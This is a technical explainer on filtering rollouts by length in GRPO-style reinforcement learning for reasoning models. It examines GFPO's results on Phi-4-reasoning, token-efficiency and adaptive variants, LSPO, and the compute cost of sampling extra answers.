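The filter changes only the advantages, so a developer can combine it with either way of averaging the loss, or with Dr. GRPO's corrections. Shrivastava and colleagues averaged per token, and the divisor in their formula counts the tokens of all G rollouts, including the discarded ones. In the example, the kept rollouts contain 26,000 of the 83,000 tokens, so each kept token has about a third of the weight it would have if the divisor counted only kept tokens. The lower weight probably matters little, because their optimiser, Adam, largely cancels a uniform change in update size. However, it makes the KL penalty somewhat stronger relative to the rewards.

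### Zero advantage is different from zero reward

TRL, Hugging Face's open-source library for training language models, added GFPO in September 2025. During the code review, a maintainer suggested filtering inside the reward function by returning no reward for long rollouts. Peter-Chou (2025), who contributed the code, objected that TRL would turn each missing reward into a zero and include the zeros in the group's mean and standard deviation.

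His example was a group of eight in which the two kept rollouts have rewards of 2 and 6. Under GFPO those two form their own group, with advantages of −1 and +1. If the six discarded rollouts instead count as having zero reward, the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, so the kept rollouts get +0.5 and +2.5 and each discarded one gets −0.5. The update would then reinforce the weaker of the two kept rollouts, whereas GFPO discourages it. It would also amount to a length penalty on the six long rollouts, including any that were right, and might well shorten answers.

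TRL's version removes the discarded rollouts before it computes advantages. The user sets the number of rollouts to keep and supplies the function that scores them, so the ranking need not use length. Hugging Face's *Experimental Features* lists the GFPO trainer with a warning that anything in the library's experimental part may change or disappear in any release. According to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0*, promotion to the stable part depends on how much people use a method compared with the effort of maintaining it, so the trainer's place in the experimental part is little evidence that anyone trains models this way.

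### What the argument for the filter needs

GRPO scores each answer with a single number, the reward, so a developer who wants answers to be both correct and short must decide how to weigh length against correctness. Shrivastava and colleagues consider this difficult, especially when the developer wants other qualities too. GFPO instead uses length to select which sampled answers enter the update, then uses the reward to determine which of those the model should favor.

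Their case has three premises:

- A larger sample contains short answers of good quality.
- Training only on those answers acts as an implicit form of reward shaping, meaning that it steers the model as a change to the reward would.
- Correctness still counts, because the reward compares the kept answers with each other.

Any large sample contains some answers that are short for the model. The k shortest of G sit, on average, at the (k + 1)/(2(G + 1)) quantile of the model's lengths. For eight of 16 that is the 26th percentile, compared with the 50th for an unfiltered group. Their quality is less certain because it depends on whether the model can sometimes solve the problem briefly. If the model solves a problem one time in ten regardless of length, the eight shortest of 16 include at least one right answer 57 per cent of the time, the same as for eight unfiltered answers. If it solves the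 problem only with long answers, the filter may discard every right answer in the sample.

The larger sample also does less to shorten the kept answers than the argument implies. Keeping the shortest four of eight would put the kept answers at the 28th percentile of length on average, almost as short as the shortest eight of 16. The extra eight rollouts leave a full set of eight to train on after half are discarded.

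The claim about implicit reward shaping is the hardest to assess. Advantages within the kept set always add up to zero, so the update does not reinforce the short answers as a group. In the example above, the four shortest rollouts include more right answers than the four longest, so GRPO gives the shortest a total advantage of +1.03 and the longest a total of −1.03. GFPO gives both halves a total of zero, which removes GRPO's preference for the short half.

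The filter helps when GRPO's update favours longer answers. This could happen on hard problems, if longer attempts succeed more often, or through per-token averaging, if long correct answers carry enough weight, as Shrivastava and colleagues suspect. Answers grew longer under GRPO in their run, so training on the longer rollouts was plausibly part of the cause. The update might favour different lengths on another model or set of problems.

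Correctness counts only if rewards differ within the kept set, and under a right-or-wrong reward they don't differ when all eight kept answers are right. The Phi-4 reward also subtracts a penalty for repeating the same short sequences of text. Eight short right answers would all earn the full accuracy score and differ only in their repetition penalties. Dividing by a tiny standard deviation scales these differences up to full size, so on easy problems the training may reward whichever short answers repeat themselves least. GRPO has the same property, so this cannot explain the whole difference between the two methods. But a shortest-k filter with a plain right-or-wrong reward would lack this pressure towards brevity.

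### The experiment on Phi-4-reasoning

Shrivastava and colleagues started from the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning and a pool of 72,000 mathematics problems. A run of 100 steps, with 64 problems per step, used 6,400 of them, the same ones Microsoft had used to train Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

The baseline was GRPO with eight rollouts per problem. For the main test of the filter, the model sampled 16 and the update used the shortest eight, so both methods trained on 51,200 rollouts in total, although the filtered run had to generate 102,400. The other settings were the same:

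| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 32 Nvidia H100 processors |
| Learning rate | 0.0000001, after a warm-up of 10 steps |
| KL penalty coefficient | 0.001 |
| Entropy bonus coefficient | 0.001 |
| Sampling temperature | 1.0 |
| Maximum context | 32,000 tokens, with 1,000 reserved for the problem |

The entropy bonus rewards the model for keeping its next-token probabilities spread out. This bonus may matter more for a length filter than for GRPO, since the filter needs answers of different lengths to choose from. Both runs also used a modified clipping rule that limits a token's effect on the update when its advantage is negative and its probability ratio is large.

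The reward already penalized very long correct answers, but answers still grew longer under GRPO, which was one reason for trying a filter. The experiment therefore measures what the filter adds to a weak length penalty.

Eight rollouts is a sensible size for the baseline because training on a random eight of 16 would give the same expected update. The comparison therefore comes close to isolating the effect of choosing by length, but it does not show what GRPO would have achieved by training on all 16 rollouts.

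For the evaluation, the models answered each AIME problem 32 times, each GPQA question five times, each LiveCodeBench problem three times and each Omni-MATH problem once. A program extracted the final answers to the mathematics and science questions, and GPT-4o extracted them when the program failed to.

### How to read excess length reduction

To measure success, Shrivastava and colleagues defined *excess length reduction* (ELR), which is the share of the length added by GRPO that another method avoids adding:

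$$\text{ELR}=\frac{L_{\text{GRPO}}-L_{\text{GFPO}}}{L_{\text{GRPO}}-L_{\text{start}}}$$

Here *L* is the mean answer length on a benchmark, and "start" refers to the model before reinforcement learning. An ELR of zero means the answers are as long as GRPO's, and 100 per cent means they are as long as the starting model's. The value is negative if the answers are longer than GRPO's, and exceeds 100 per cent if they are shorter than the starting model's.

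Averaged over the five benchmarks, answers were about 9,500 tokens long before reinforcement learning, 13,000 after GRPO and 12,000 after training on the shortest eight of 16 answers. The filter avoided about 1,000 of the 3,500 tokens that GRPO added, so the ELR is about 30 per cent. The full answers are about 8 per cent shorter than with GRPO.

The two percentages differ because ELR excludes the length that answers had before training. The percentage of tokens saved is ELR multiplied by the share of GRPO's answer length that training had added, which is 27 per cent on average here. An ELR of 100 per cent would therefore save only 27 per cent of the tokens on average. The share varies between benchmarks. The filter's ELR was almost identical on AIME 2025 and GPQA (23.8 and 23.7 per cent), but the filter saved 6 per cent of the tokens on AIME 2025 and 9 per cent on GPQA, where GRPO had lengthened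 the answers by a larger proportion.

The headline figures in the August 2025 preprint, reductions in length inflation of 46 to 71 per cent, come from a stricter filter that keeps four of 24 sampled answers. With this filter, answers averaged about 11,000 tokens, 15 per cent fewer than with GRPO.

ELR also counts all of the added length as "excess," although the formula does not separate wasted tokens from any that contributed to GRPO's higher AIME scores.

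### Results for the shortest eight of 16

| Benchmark | Accuracy, GRPO (%) | Accuracy, shortest 8 of 16 (%) | Mean length, GRPO | Mean length, shortest 8 of 16 | Fewer tokens (%) | ELR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 72.4 | 70.2 | 14,800 | 13,900 | 6 | 23.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.7 | 77.9 | 13,300 | 12,300 | 8 | 33.0 |
| Omni-MATH | 86.0 | 89.3 | 12,700 | 11,800 | 7 | 31.5 |
| GPQA | 67.5 | 70.0 | 10,700 | 9,700 | 9 | 23.7 |
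| LiveCodeBench | 56.7 | 59.8 | 13,900 | 12,600 | 9 | 36.5 |
| Average | 72.1 | 73.4 | 13,000 | 12,000 | 8 | 29.7 |

Answers became shorter on all five benchmarks, and accuracy was higher than GRPO's on four of them. Average accuracy was 73.4 per cent, the highest of any filter in the preprint, although other filters shortened the answers more.

The programming result is the most informative about what the model learned. The training included no programming problems, yet the filter avoided more than a third of the length that GRPO had added to programming answers, its best ELR on any benchmark. Since the model can't have learned shorter ways to write programs from mathematics problems, both kinds of training probably changed how long it reasons in general, and the filter kept that reasoning shorter on all kinds of problems.

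Shrivastava and colleagues compared accuracies with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between two models' success rates on each problem by size and checks whether the positive and negative differences balance. They found no statistically significant difference between GRPO and any version of GFPO, whether GFPO scored higher or lower. The extra three points on Omni-MATH and LiveCodeBench are therefore weak evidence that filtering improves accuracy.

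The test also does not establish that filtering preserved accuracy. On AIME 2025, the filtered model lost about a quarter of the accuracy gained with GRPO. Each AIME competition has only 30 problems, so the test could easily miss a real drop of two points. Answering each problem 32 times makes the estimate for that problem more precise but doesn't add problems. The test cannot account for differences between training runs either, and the preprint reports only one trained model per setting.

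Other figures for AIME 2025 suggest that the filter's effect was mild. Before reinforcement learning, 28 per cent of answers ran to 15,000 tokens or more. This rose to 46.8 per cent with GRPO, and to 42.1 per cent when training kept only the shortest eight of 16 answers. The model solved 21 of the 30 problems at least 70 per cent of the time with GRPO, and 20 with the filter.

A simpler explanation for the AIME 2025 result is that the filtered model is roughly a GRPO model with less training. Answers grew longer during the GRPO run, so stopping it earlier would also have given shorter answers. If accuracy and length rose in proportion, the GRPO model would have scored about 70.5 per cent when its answers averaged 13,900 tokens. The filtered model scored 70.2 per cent at that length.

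The same calculation puts the filtered model two to four points ahead on each of the other four benchmarks, so the filter may have done more than slow training. But those margins are no larger than the differences that were not statistically significant, and accuracy may not rise in proportion to answer length. Comparing the filtered model with earlier GRPO checkpoints at matching answer lengths would be a better test.

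### The later version and other models

Shrivastava and colleagues published a revised version at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, with comparisons that the preprint lacked. GFPO outperformed Dr. GRPO in both accuracy and length reduction. Dr. GRPO is the obvious lower-compute alternative because it removes a known cause of length growth without extra sampling. The revised version also reports that GFPO works across model sizes and families, whereas the preprint tested only one 14-billion-parameter model.

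The revised version's headline result is a cut in length inflation of up to 85 per cent. In the preprint, the filter that ranks rollouts by reward per token achieved a cut of about that size on AIME 2024. The revised version also reports that GFPO lengthens training by 7 per cent and makes the finished model's responses about 30 per cent faster, saving 90 seconds on hard queries. The speed-up probably also comes from a stronger filter, since generating 8 per cent fewer tokens would be unlikely to save nearly a third of the time.

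## Ranking by reward per token, and keeping more answers on hard problems

The largest cuts in length in the GFPO preprint came from changing how rollouts were ranked, without sampling more of them. Shrivastava and colleagues ranked 16 rollouts by reward divided by length in tokens, a ratio they call *token efficiency*, and trained on the top eight. The run was otherwise the same as the one that kept the eight shortest. They reasoned that a long answer should be kept if it earns enough reward to justify its length.

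A right-or-wrong reward gives long and short right answers the same reward. Ranking by reward per token therefore mainly changes which wrong answers the filter keeps, and the change depends on how the reward scores wrong answers.

### How the reward scale changes the ranking

Ranking by reward per token puts the shortest right answers first, because their rewards are positive. If wrong answers score −1, longer ones rank above shorter ones. A wrong answer of 16,000 tokens scores −1/16 per thousand tokens, which is higher than the −1/5 for one of 5,000 tokens. If wrong answers score 0, they all tie, and their order depends on something unrelated to length, such as the order in which the model sampled them.

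GRPO gives the same advantages under both scales because it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Switching from −1 to 0 therefore has no effect in an ordinary GRPO run, but it can change which answers a token-efficiency filter keeps.

The table gives the reward per thousand tokens for six rollouts. The last column assumes no repetition and uses the reward from the Phi-4 runs, which the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* defines as 8/13 of the accuracy score plus 1/13 of the repetition score.

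| Rollout | Wrong scores −1 | Wrong scores 0 | Phi-4 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 6,000 tokens | +0.167 | +0.167 | +0.103 |
| Right, 12,000 tokens | +0.083 | +0.083 | +0.051 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −0.500 | 0 | −0.221 |
| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | −0.200 | 0 | −0.062 |
| Wrong, 16,000 tokens | −0.063 | 0 | −0.019 |
| Wrong, cut off at 31,744 tokens | −0.032 | 0 | −0.010 |

If the filter keeps four of these under the Phi-4 reward, it keeps both right answers and the two longest wrong ones. Each right answer then gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. With per-token averaging, the wrong answers have more than two and a half times the weight of the right ones, because they contain 47,744 tokens against 18,000. Keeping the four shortest would also give each right answer about +1, but the wrong answers kept would be those of 2,000 and 5,000 tokens, with advantages of about −1.13 and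 −0.86. The shorter one gets the larger penalty because the Phi-4 reward scores very short wrong answers lower.

The rollout that reached the length limit ranks highest among the failures. Even with a repetition score of −1, its reward would be −0.012 per thousand tokens, and it would still rank above the 16,000-token failure.

Partial credit changes the ranking again. If a wrong answer earns 0.1 for correct formatting, shorter wrong answers rank above longer ones. A wrong answer of 1,500 tokens then also ranks above a correct answer of 16,000 tokens.

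Shrivastava and colleagues argue that penalising long failures trims filler that a shortest-k filter can't remove. A shortest-k filter gives no reward signal for token positions past the end of the longest rollout it keeps, so it has to rely on the KL penalty to hold down the probability of those late tokens, whereas the token-efficiency filter lowers it directly. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *QLPO*, likewise attribute much of the shortening under their own filter to long wrong answers.

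Shrivastava and colleagues also say that short correct answers get the strongest reinforcement and long correct answers get less. That difference can only apply to answers over 25,600 tokens, since the Phi-4 reward gives every correct answer up to that length the same accuracy score. If fewer than eight of the 16 rollouts are correct, the filter keeps all the correct ones, however long, and fills the remaining places with the longest failures. If eight or more are correct, it normally keeps the eight shortest correct answers and no failures. The pressure against long failures therefore comes from problems that the model fails more than half the time.

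### Results of ranking by reward per token

| Benchmark | Accuracy, GRPO (%) | Accuracy, token efficiency (%) | Mean length, GRPO | Mean length, token efficiency | Fewer tokens (%) | ELR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 72.4 | 69.5 | 14,800 | 12,000 | 19 | 70.9 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.7 | 76.4 | 13,300 | 10,600 | 20 | 84.6 |
| Omni-MATH | 86.0 | 87.4 | 12,700 | 10,100 | 20 | 82.6 |
| GPQA | 67.5 | 68.5 | 10,700 | 7,500 | 30 | 79.7 |
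| LiveCodeBench | 56.7 | 57.0 | 13,900 | 11,000 | 21 | 79.7 |
| Average | 72.1 | 71.7 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 22 | 79.5 |

The filter avoided 71 to 85 per cent of the length that GRPO added, reducing the average length from 13,000 to 10,200 tokens. Keeping the eight shortest of 16 rollouts had reduced it only to 12,000. Both methods sampled and kept the same number of rollouts, so the ranking rule appears to explain most of the difference. Average accuracy was 1.7 points lower than with the eight shortest.

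Compared with GRPO, accuracy fell on both AIME competitions and rose slightly on the other three benchmarks. None of the differences was statistically significant, although the test has little power on competitions this small. The 2.9-point drop on AIME 2025 is about a third of what GRPO had gained. The model solved 18 of the 30 problems at least 70 per cent of the time, compared with 21 under GRPO.

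Less GRPO training is a weaker explanation for these results than for those from keeping the eight shortest answers. By the same proportional estimate, a GRPO model averaging 12,000 tokens on AIME 2025 would score about 66.5 per cent, three points below the filtered model. The gap on AIME 2024 is similar, though both estimates are rough.

The filter shortened answers most on easy problems. Its ELR was 121.6 per cent on the easiest quarter of AIME 2025, which means the answers were shorter than before reinforcement learning, and 56.5 per cent on the hardest quarter. Shrivastava and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that the filter keeps long answers with high rewards, which are common on hard problems. Their explanation is consistent with ranking by reward per token, since the filter keeps every right answer when right answers are scarce.

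Accuracy also varied more from one checkpoint to the next. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that long correct and long incorrect answers share passages, such as opening algebra, so the update both raises and lowers the probability of the same text. They did not test this explanation, and GRPO has the same conflict to some degree.

A second possible cause is that fewer problems provide a signal about correctness. If the model solves a problem half the time, 60 per cent of groups of 16 contain at least eight right answers. The kept set then has no wrong answers, and the advantages come mostly from the repetition penalty. Under GRPO with eight rollouts, fewer than 1 per cent of groups for such a problem would be entirely right or entirely wrong.

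No other group has confirmed the token-efficiency results on the original set-up. Nohara and colleagues tested only the simplest filter, keeping the shortest eight of 16 answers, and could not reproduce the shortening.

### Keeping more answers on harder problems

Shrivastava and colleagues' other variant, Adaptive Difficulty GFPO, ranks by length but changes the retained number from problem to problem. It treats the average reward of a problem's 16 rollouts as an estimate of difficulty, with a low average meaning a hard problem. For each problem, the program does the following:

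1. It averages the rewards of all 16 rollouts.
2. It adds that average to a running summary of every problem seen so far. The summary is a *t-digest*, a compact structure that estimates percentiles without storing every value.
3. It compares the average with the summary's quartiles and labels the problem easy, medium, hard or very hard.
4. It keeps the shortest four rollouts if the problem is easy, six if it is medium, and eight if it is hard or very hard.

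For the first few steps, while the summary contains too few problems to be reliable, it keeps eight every time.

On average, the kept rollouts are at about the 15th percentile of the model's response lengths on easy problems and the 26th on hard ones. The aim is to filter more aggressively on problems the model already solves, while keeping more attempts to learn from on those it often fails. If the model solves a problem one time in ten regardless of response length, keeping eight rollouts instead of four raises the chance of including a correct one from 34 to 57 per cent.

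With equal numbers of problems at each level, the variant keeps 6.5 rollouts per problem, so the closest fixed filter keeps the shortest six of 16:

| Benchmark | ELR, shortest 6 of 16 (%) | ELR, adaptive (%) | Accuracy, shortest 6 of 16 (%) | Accuracy, adaptive (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 25.6 | 50.8 | 70.1 | 70.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 35.6 | 52.9 | 76.9 | 76.6 |
| Omni-MATH | 43.7 | 35.1 | 87.8 | 88.9 |
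| GPQA | 38.8 | 41.7 | 68.3 | 70.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.2 | 49.4 | 58.3 | 57.2 |
| Average | 36.2 | 46.0 | 72.3 | 72.9 |

The adaptive filter avoided more of the added length on four benchmarks and less on Omni-MATH. Its advantage in average answer length is modest, at 11,400 tokens against 11,800. A fixed filter that kept only the shortest four of 16 answers came close, at 11,500 tokens and 72.0 per cent accuracy.

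Some of these gaps may be chance. On AIME 2025, keeping eight of 24 rollouts gave an ELR of 54.4 per cent, while keeping six of 24 gave only 41.0 per cent, although the stricter filter should have cut more. A ten-point gap between two single runs is therefore weak evidence about the filters.

The adaptive filter is strictest on easy problems, yet its ELR on AIME 2025 was 37.7 per cent on the easiest quarter and 60.3 per cent on the hardest, the reverse of what its design would suggest. It also did worse than the fixed filter on Omni-MATH, where the model's accuracy was highest. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the model learns to be brief on easier problems and carries this over to hard ones. But a filter that keeps four rollouts on every problem should train the model to be at least as brief on easy ones, and its ELR on AIME 2025 was only 38.0 per cent. Keeping more attempts at hard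 problems may have helped, or the result may be partly noise.

### Problems that no sample solves

If all 16 rollouts are wrong and every wrong answer scores −1, ranking by token efficiency keeps the eight longest failures, which then all get zero advantage. Long failures are strongly penalised only if the kept set includes at least one right answer to compare them with. So the model learns nothing about length from the problems where it may waste the most tokens, even though the developer has generated 16 long rollouts for each. He and colleagues used eight rollouts per problem, and only 62.4 per cent of the generated samples remained after they dropped groups in which every answer got the same reward.

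Suppose the eight shortest rollouts are all failures, one of 2,000 tokens and seven of more than 3,702, and none has a repetition penalty. If a filter keeps the eight shortest, the 2,000-token failure gets an advantage of −2.65 under the Phi-4 reward, and the others get +0.38 each. The adaptive filter would probably label the problem very hard and keep the same eight. The token-efficiency filter would discard the 2,000-token failure because it ranks last in reward per token.

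Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, calls these *phantom advantages*. They look like a signal about correctness, but every answer in the group is wrong. Yu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with a reward that subtracted up to 0.3 for length, so the shortest answer in an all-wrong group scored best. Accuracy fell from about 71.5 per cent to an average of 8.0 per cent over four runs of 40 steps, and final answers shrank to between 3 and 18 tokens. When Yu gave zero advantage to every group whose answers were all correct or all wrong, accuracy rose to 75.4 per cent.

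The check has to use the right-or-wrong outcome. When Yu applied it to the length-adjusted reward, all-wrong groups passed because their scores differed slightly, and accuracy ended at 4.0 per cent. Removing the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO does, also prevented the collapse in a single run. With a length filter, the check should cover the kept rollouts, since filtering a mixed group of 16 can leave eight rollouts that are all wrong.

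In one run without outcome filtering, Yu tried a reward that favoured long failures, as Phi-4's does, and accuracy held at 73.6 per cent. The Phi-4 design is therefore probably safer than a penalty that rewards giving up early, although it can make answers longer.

### Problems that every sample solves

When all 16 sampled answers are right, ranking by token efficiency normally selects the same answers as ranking by length. With a plain right-or-wrong reward, the update is then zero whether the filter keeps eight answers or only four, as the adaptive filter does.

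The stricter cut matters when the model is nearly always right. Suppose 15 of 16 answers are right and the wrong one has a random length. A kept set of eight includes the wrong answer half the time, and a kept set of four includes it a quarter of the time. If the wrong answer is longer than most, as failures often are, both filters drop it more often. With a plain reward, keeping fewer answers on easy problems therefore mostly means training less on them. Ranking by token efficiency has the same effect on a wider range of problems, since eight right answers out of 16 are enough to fill a kept set of eight.

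### Noisy problems that look hard

Average reward is low when a problem is hard, but also when its answer key is wrong or the checking program misreads correct answers. The adaptive filter can't separate these cases. It also has little data on each problem, because each appeared only once in the run. For a problem that the model solves half the time, the share of right answers in a group of 16 has a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points, enough to move some problems into the wrong quarter.

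A wrong answer key does the most damage when one mistaken rollout matches it. Suppose the other 15 rollouts are correct, but the program marks them wrong. The adaptive filter would probably label the problem very hard and keep eight rollouts. If length is unrelated to the mistake, those eight include the mistaken rollout half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if the filter kept four. The token-efficiency filter always keeps the mistaken rollout, because it is the only one with a positive reward. That rollout then gets an advantage of about +2.65, while the update penalises seven correct answers that the filter chose because they are long.

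Random errors may do less harm. Yu flipped some of the right-or-wrong outcomes while using the outcome check. Final accuracy was 74.5 per cent with 5 per cent of outcomes flipped and 75.6 per cent with 15 per cent flipped, close to the 75.4 per cent without errors. The flips did make uniform groups look mixed, so the share of groups that passed the check at the end of training rose from 22 per cent without errors to 50 per cent at the lower error rate and 69 per cent at the higher one. Yu's runs did not filter by length, and random flips are milder than a wrong answer key, which produces the same error every time.

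### Selecting whole problems by average length

Length can also decide which problems enter the update. Chen, Koenig and Dilkina (2025) introduced Length-aware Sampling for Policy Optimization (LSPO) mainly to raise accuracy, and hoped it would also shorten answers. The model samples eight answers to each problem in a large batch. LSPO drops problems whose answers are all right or all wrong, then ranks the rest by average answer length. It keeps the 30 per cent of problems with the shortest answers and those between the 65th and 95th percentiles, and samples more problems until the training batch is full.

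LSPO uses every answer to a selected problem in the update, so it does not favour short answers over long ones to the same problem. Chen and colleagues reasoned that a short average answer length indicates a problem the model solves with confidence, while a long average indicates one where it is unsure and further training is likely to shorten its answers. They excluded the 5 per cent of problems with the longest averages because including them could lower accuracy.

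The LSPO experiments covered two models, of 4 and 7 billion parameters, and three training algorithms, with 24 hours of training per run. LSPO raised average accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks in all six comparisons, by 0.7 to 2.4 points. Sampling took roughly 60 per cent more computation, but every run had the same amount of time, so the gains already account for this. Answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, so the results may not apply to models that reason for 10,000 tokens.

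Chen and colleagues then varied which lengths to keep, using the 7-billion-parameter model and DAPO. Each filtered run kept 60 per cent of the problems that had mixed results:

| Problems kept, by average answer length | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| All, with no length filter | 37.9 |
| Shortest 60% | 37.7 |
| 20th to 80th percentile | 37.3 |
| Longest 60% | 37.6 |
| Shortest 30% and 60th to 90th percentile | 37.8 |
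| Shortest 30% and 65th to 95th percentile | 38.6 |

Training on the middle lengths did worst among these, which fits their reasoning. But only one of the five selections beat using no length filter, and moving that selection's upper band down by five percentile points removed the whole 0.7-point gain. Either the method is very sensitive to that band or much of the gain is due to chance. The six positive comparisons make pure chance less likely, though they share most of their set-up.

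Two other versions also failed to help. Selecting problems by the model's success rate, using the same percentile bands, gave 37.8 per cent. Setting the cutoffs by length in tokens gave 36.8 per cent, because too few problems qualified at some stages and the program needed nearly 20 rounds of sampling to fill a batch, leaving time for fewer training steps.

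## How many answers to sample, how many to keep, and what it costs

Every filter described so far makes the model write answers that the update ignores, so a developer has to weigh the benefit of shorter output against the compute needed to generate the extra answers. The group size G determines how many answers the model writes. The retained number k determines how many answers the training compares and most of the compute the update uses. The retained fraction k/G determines how strongly the filter selects for short answers. Changing one of these always changes another, so it's easy to credit the wrong one for a result. For example, keeping eight of 24 answers instead of eight of 16 enlarges the group and also lowers the fraction from a half to a third.

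### Seven filters on the same model

Shrivastava and colleagues trained Phi-4-reasoning with seven versions of the shortest-k filter. The results below are averages over their five benchmarks. The third column applies the formula (k + 1)/(2(G + 1)) given earlier.

| Answers kept | Retained fraction (%) | Mean length percentile of kept answers | Accuracy (%) | Mean length | ELR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
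| GRPO, all 8 | 100 | 50 | 72.1 | 13,000 | 0 |
| 6 of 8 | 75 | 39 | 72.7 | 12,900 | 4.8 |
| 8 of 16 | 50 | 26 | 73.4 | 12,000 | 29.7 |
| 6 of 16 | 38 | 21 | 72.3 | 11,800 | 36.2 |
| 4 of 16 | 25 | 15 | 72.0 | 11,500 | 44.2 |
| 8 of 24 | 33 | 18 | 71.7 | 11,100 | 54.1 |
| 6 of 24 | 25 | 14 | 72.2 | 11,400 | 47.1 |
| 4 of 24 | 17 | 10 | 72.3 | 11,000 | 58.2 |

Dropping the two longest of eight answers barely shortened the model's output, and on Omni-MATH the output became slightly longer than under GRPO. Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that shortening the model's reasoning requires sampling more answers. But six of eight is also the mildest filter in the table, so the result could come from the small group, the high fraction kept, or both. Keeping four of eight would have been a better test, because it selects almost as strongly as eight of 16 without extra sampling, but they did not train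 that version. A better argument for a larger group is that it leaves more answers to compare after a strict cut, so fewer of the kept sets contain only correct or only incorrect answers.

With 16 answers sampled, each reduction in the number kept shortened the output further. Keeping four instead of eight raised the ELR by 14.5 points, compared with only 4.1 points when 24 were sampled. Shrivastava and colleagues recommend keeping 25 to 33 per cent of the answers, since smaller fractions add little. This range overlaps with the 25 to 50 per cent that Xu and colleagues suggest for PODS, which filters answers by reward.

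Two filters in the table keep a quarter of the answers. Keeping six of 24 avoided slightly more of the added length than keeping four of 16 (47.1 against 44.2 per cent). Shrivastava and colleagues attribute this to the larger group's better chance of containing good short answers. That explanation is doubtful, because the kept answers are at almost the same length percentile in both cases (14 and 15, respectively). It is at least as plausible that the difference comes from having six answers to compare instead of four.

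The gap could also be due to chance. Keeping eight of 24 answers shortened the output more than keeping six of 24, both on average and on AIME 2025. Judging by the percentiles, eight of 24 should fall between six and four of 16, at an ELR of about 40 per cent, but it reached 54.1. On AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench it also shortened the output more than four of 24. The preprint's "32 independent runs" for AIME 2025 are repeated evaluations of the same trained model, so each row comes from a single training run. If chance can move a result by about ten points, the table supports the broad trend towards shorter output at lower fractions, but not the ranking of neighbouring rows.

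Accuracy ranges from 71.7 to 73.4 per cent across the filters and shows no clear trend.

### Other uses for the extra answers

The filters that sampled 24 answers per problem used three times as many samples as the GRPO baseline. A developer could instead use that many samples to run GRPO on all 24 answers or to train for three times as many steps, but the experiment included neither control.

Results from ordinary GRPO suggest that the first option would raise accuracy at least a little. In experiments that took about 120,000 hours on Nvidia H200 processors, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (*IsoCompute Playbook*, 2026) tried different ways of dividing a fixed budget of rollouts between problems per step, answers per problem (the group size) and training steps. Small groups improved fastest at first, but larger groups kept improving for longer, so the best group size rose with the budget until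 it reached a ceiling. The ceiling was lower on hard problems, but on problems that the starting model solved 30 to 60 per cent of the time it was about 512 answers per problem, far above the eight in the Phi-4 baseline.

Cheng and colleagues also found that larger groups make the model more reliable on easy problems, which it can already solve, and turn up rare successes on hard ones. A shortest-k filter loses some of the benefit on hard problems because it discards any rare success that is among the longer answers.

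The best group size depends on the set-up. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that, for a fixed sampling budget, accuracy generally rose and then fell as the group grew from four answers to 128. On MATH, the best size was usually 64, rising to 128 with a larger budget.

Gains can also be small for the price. In *C-GRPO* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained on GSM8K for 300 steps on one processor, with every answer entering the update:

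| Group size | Accuracy (%) | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.8 | 3.6 |
| 16 | 54.2 | 6.2 |
| 32 | 54.8 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 55.1 | 22.8 |

The standard error on such accuracies is 2.5 to 3.5 points, so the entire gain from eight to 64 answers could be noise. None of these three experiments filtered by length, so they do not identify the best group size for a length filter. They do show that the extra answers have a competing use, whose value varies widely.

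A developer can also avoid some of the waste by choosing problems before the model answers them. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) found that the small model Qwen3-1.7B got either none or all of eight answers right on 51.4 per cent of 37,970 mathematics problems. Its method sorts the problems into nine bins by the untrained model's success rate, tracks how much the rewards in each bin currently vary, and favours those where they vary most. DAPO, which generates groups of answers and then discards groups that are all right or all wrong, needed 2.1 times as many rollouts to reach the same accuracy.

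To work with length filters, Koyluoglu's method would have to track how much rewards vary among the kept answers, because variation across the full group would be a poor guide.

### Where the time goes in a training step

*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) describes four phases of a training step that take noticeable time. The model generates the answers, a program scores them, the optimiser updates the model, and the system copies the new parameters to the processors that will generate the next batch.

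Generation usually takes the most time. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollPacker*, timed GRPO on a 14-billion-parameter model with eight answers per problem and 32 processors, a set-up much like the Phi-4 run except that answers stopped at 16,000 tokens:

| Task | Generation (%) | Scoring (%) | Update (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 72 | 5 | 23 |
| Programming | 66 | 13 | 21 |
| Answers scored by another model | 71 | 7 | 22 |

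The share of time spent generating answers varies with their length. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements ranging from about 70 to over 90 per cent. In their own tests, generation took 49 per cent of the time on ordinary requests and 58 per cent on a version with longer reasoning.

Extra generation often takes less time than extra updates, because adding one more answer to a batch takes less time than the average answer. A model generates each answer one token at a time, and the processor reads the model's parameters from memory at each step. When the model generates many answers at once, one read serves them all. In a timing test by Xu and colleagues with a 3-billion-parameter model, generation time per token fell by a factor of 21 as the number of answers per processor rose from eight to 512.

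An update can process all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel, but it requires more arithmetic per token than sampling does, and much more memory. The processor has to store the gradients and the optimiser's state, as well as intermediate results for every token until it has computed the gradients. If a batch doesn't fit in memory, the update has to run in several passes, and its time grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens.

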